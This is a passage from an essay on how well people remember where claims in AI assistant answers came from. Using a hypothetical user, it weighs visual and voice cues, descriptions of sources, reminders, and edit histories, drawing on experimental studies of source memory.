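Students in Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's study were much better at remembering who had said a word when the two speakers looked and sounded different. An assistant could try to create similar differences by showing each publisher's logo beside its claims, giving each source a colour, or reading quotations in separate voices. Zindulka and colleagues propose that writing tools use different colours, animations or ways of interacting for the user's work and the AI's. They also describe IdeationWeb, a brainstorming tool that colours human and AI ideas differently. Their experiment didn't include such cues, so it can't show whether the cues would have closed the memory gap.

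These cues would probably not work equally well. A logo usually contains the publisher's name or stands for it, so remembering the logo means remembering the source. If the assistant prints the Courier's claims in green, however, Tom has to remember both the colour and what it meant. Voices also have the drawback that, while hearing one again can bring back a source, a colleague who asks Tom about naps won't be speaking in the Courier's voice.

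Like the BBC's name on false WhatsApp messages, a Courier logo beside the coffee advice could make the advice more convincing and strengthen the mistaken belief that the Courier had printed it.

People may also remember which source a statement came from better when the sources mean different things to them, even if the sources look the same. In the third experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, participants read statements from two labelled sources. One group had two trustworthy sources, while the second had one trustworthy source and one advertising source. Source memory was better in the second group, and the difference was statistically clear but small. When participants had forgotten a statement's source, those in the second group were also more likely to guess "advertising" than those in the first were to guess the equivalent trustworthy source. A simple count of correct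 answers would not have separated this difference in guessing from the difference in memory.

On this evidence, Tom might find "the company that sells the pods" and "an independent researcher" easier to tell apart a week later than the names of two newspapers. The kind of source is also what he most needs to remember about the nap pod, because it gives him the reason for doubt.

Telling readers more about each source is another option. Eerland and Zwaan cite a 1983 study by Geiselman and Crawley, in which people listened to sentences in a male or a female voice. Listeners who had first received short descriptions of the speakers' lives were better at remembering who had said what. However, the researchers had also told these listeners that knowing about the speakers would help them remember, which may have made them try harder.

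The pub story experiments are less encouraging. For the third, Eerland and Zwaan added each character's age, home state and appearance to the start of the story. Readers of direct speech named the right character no more often than in the second experiment, which had no descriptions, and readers of indirect speech did so only slightly more often, at 62 per cent compared with 58. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an introductory sentence about the Courier's history would not improve Tom's memory much.

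### Reminding people to think about sources

A reminder can come when someone reads a claim or when they try to recall it. The classic test of reminders at recall is Lindsay and Johnson's 1989 experiment on eyewitness memory, in which people looked at a picture and then read a description that mentioned things the picture didn't contain. People often accepted the false suggestions when asked only whether each thing had been in the picture, but the effect of the misleading text disappeared when they were asked whether each thing came from the picture, the text or both.

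The question could not have added anything to people's memories, so it presumably made them examine what they remembered more carefully instead of accepting anything that felt familiar. This should help Tom if he has some memory of the Courier that he hasn't thought to use, but it can't help him if he never noticed the name. The question may also help him less than it helped the people in the study, because memories of two publishers in the same chat are more alike than memories of a picture and a text.

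Listing the possible sources may be part of what helps. Kandemirci and colleagues cite research in which young children were better at identifying how they knew something when an adult asked whether they had seen it, heard it or worked it out from a clue than when the adult just asked "How do you know?" Adults may gain less, as the older children did in Earhart and Roberts's experiment. A list can also mislead if it leaves out the right answer, as it would if someone were asked whether the coffee advice came from the Courier or the BBC.

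Outside an experiment, nobody is likely to give Tom such a list. He will have closed the chat by the time a colleague asks where he heard about naps, so an assistant would normally have to remind him while he is reading.

König and colleagues discuss a theory that readers take from a text whatever they think their task requires, which suggests how such a reminder might work. The participants in that experiment knew only that questions about the text would follow, so they may have concentrated on the nutrition advice and ignored who had written it. If the assistant told Tom, "If you pass this on, the figure comes from the Courier," he would have a reason to learn the name. But the reminder would add a sentence to every answer, and he might soon learn to skip it.

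König and colleagues mention another theory, that readers pay attention to sources when they meet conflicting information. Their participants read only one text, so they had no conflict to resolve. An assistant could point out real disagreements, for example by telling Tom that the Courier says a nap makes the drive home safer while Hellström says nobody has tested this on real roads. He would then need the two names to keep the claims apart. Pointing out disagreements also improves the answer, but it works only when sources disagree.

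Researchers could compare the two kinds of reminder using three groups of chat users. One group would see a sentence about the source during the chat, another would get a question listing the possible sources a week later, and the third would get an open question and no reminder. If only the question helped, people had stored the source without using it. If only the sentence helped, most people had probably missed the source the first time.

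### Keeping a record

Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a writing tool that records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Hoque and colleagues, who designed it, justified it by accountability, ownership and compliance with outside policies, not memory. Long after people write something, journals and courts may ask them to declare how they used AI, and Zindulka and colleagues argue that these declarations shouldn't depend on writers' memories.

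A record can be useful even if it doesn't improve memory. If Tom wrote his newsletter paragraph with a tool like this, he could open the history a month later and see that the assistant had supplied the point about naps. An ordinary chat history would work almost as well. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately gave participants no access to such records during the memory test, so their error rates measure unaided memory, not how often a user with a searchable history would give the wrong answer.

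The history helps only if Tom is unsure enough to open it, and the participants who claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own were often confident. To find out how much records help in practice, researchers would have to make the history available without telling people to use it, then count how many opened it and check whether those people had needed to.

A history of prompts and AI contributions would show that the nap claim came from the assistant, which was its immediate source. Unless the history also stored the Courier's name and a link, it could lead Tom to credit the assistant with the finding. A similar problem already exists in software development, where Zindulka and colleagues cite research on code repositories in which programmers often passed off copied snippets as their own work. A repository's history normally shows who added each line, but not where that person found it.

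Records also capture ideas less well than text. A tool can log every sentence that Tom pastes from a chat, but if he reads the advice about naps and types up the point himself the next day, the document's history will show only his own typing. Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system's influence on people's thinking is much harder to capture than its contributions to their text, and they suggest saving prompts and drafts together to make some of that influence visible. A log of pasted text would miss the chatbot's ideas that people had reworded, and people remembered the source of those ideas worst.
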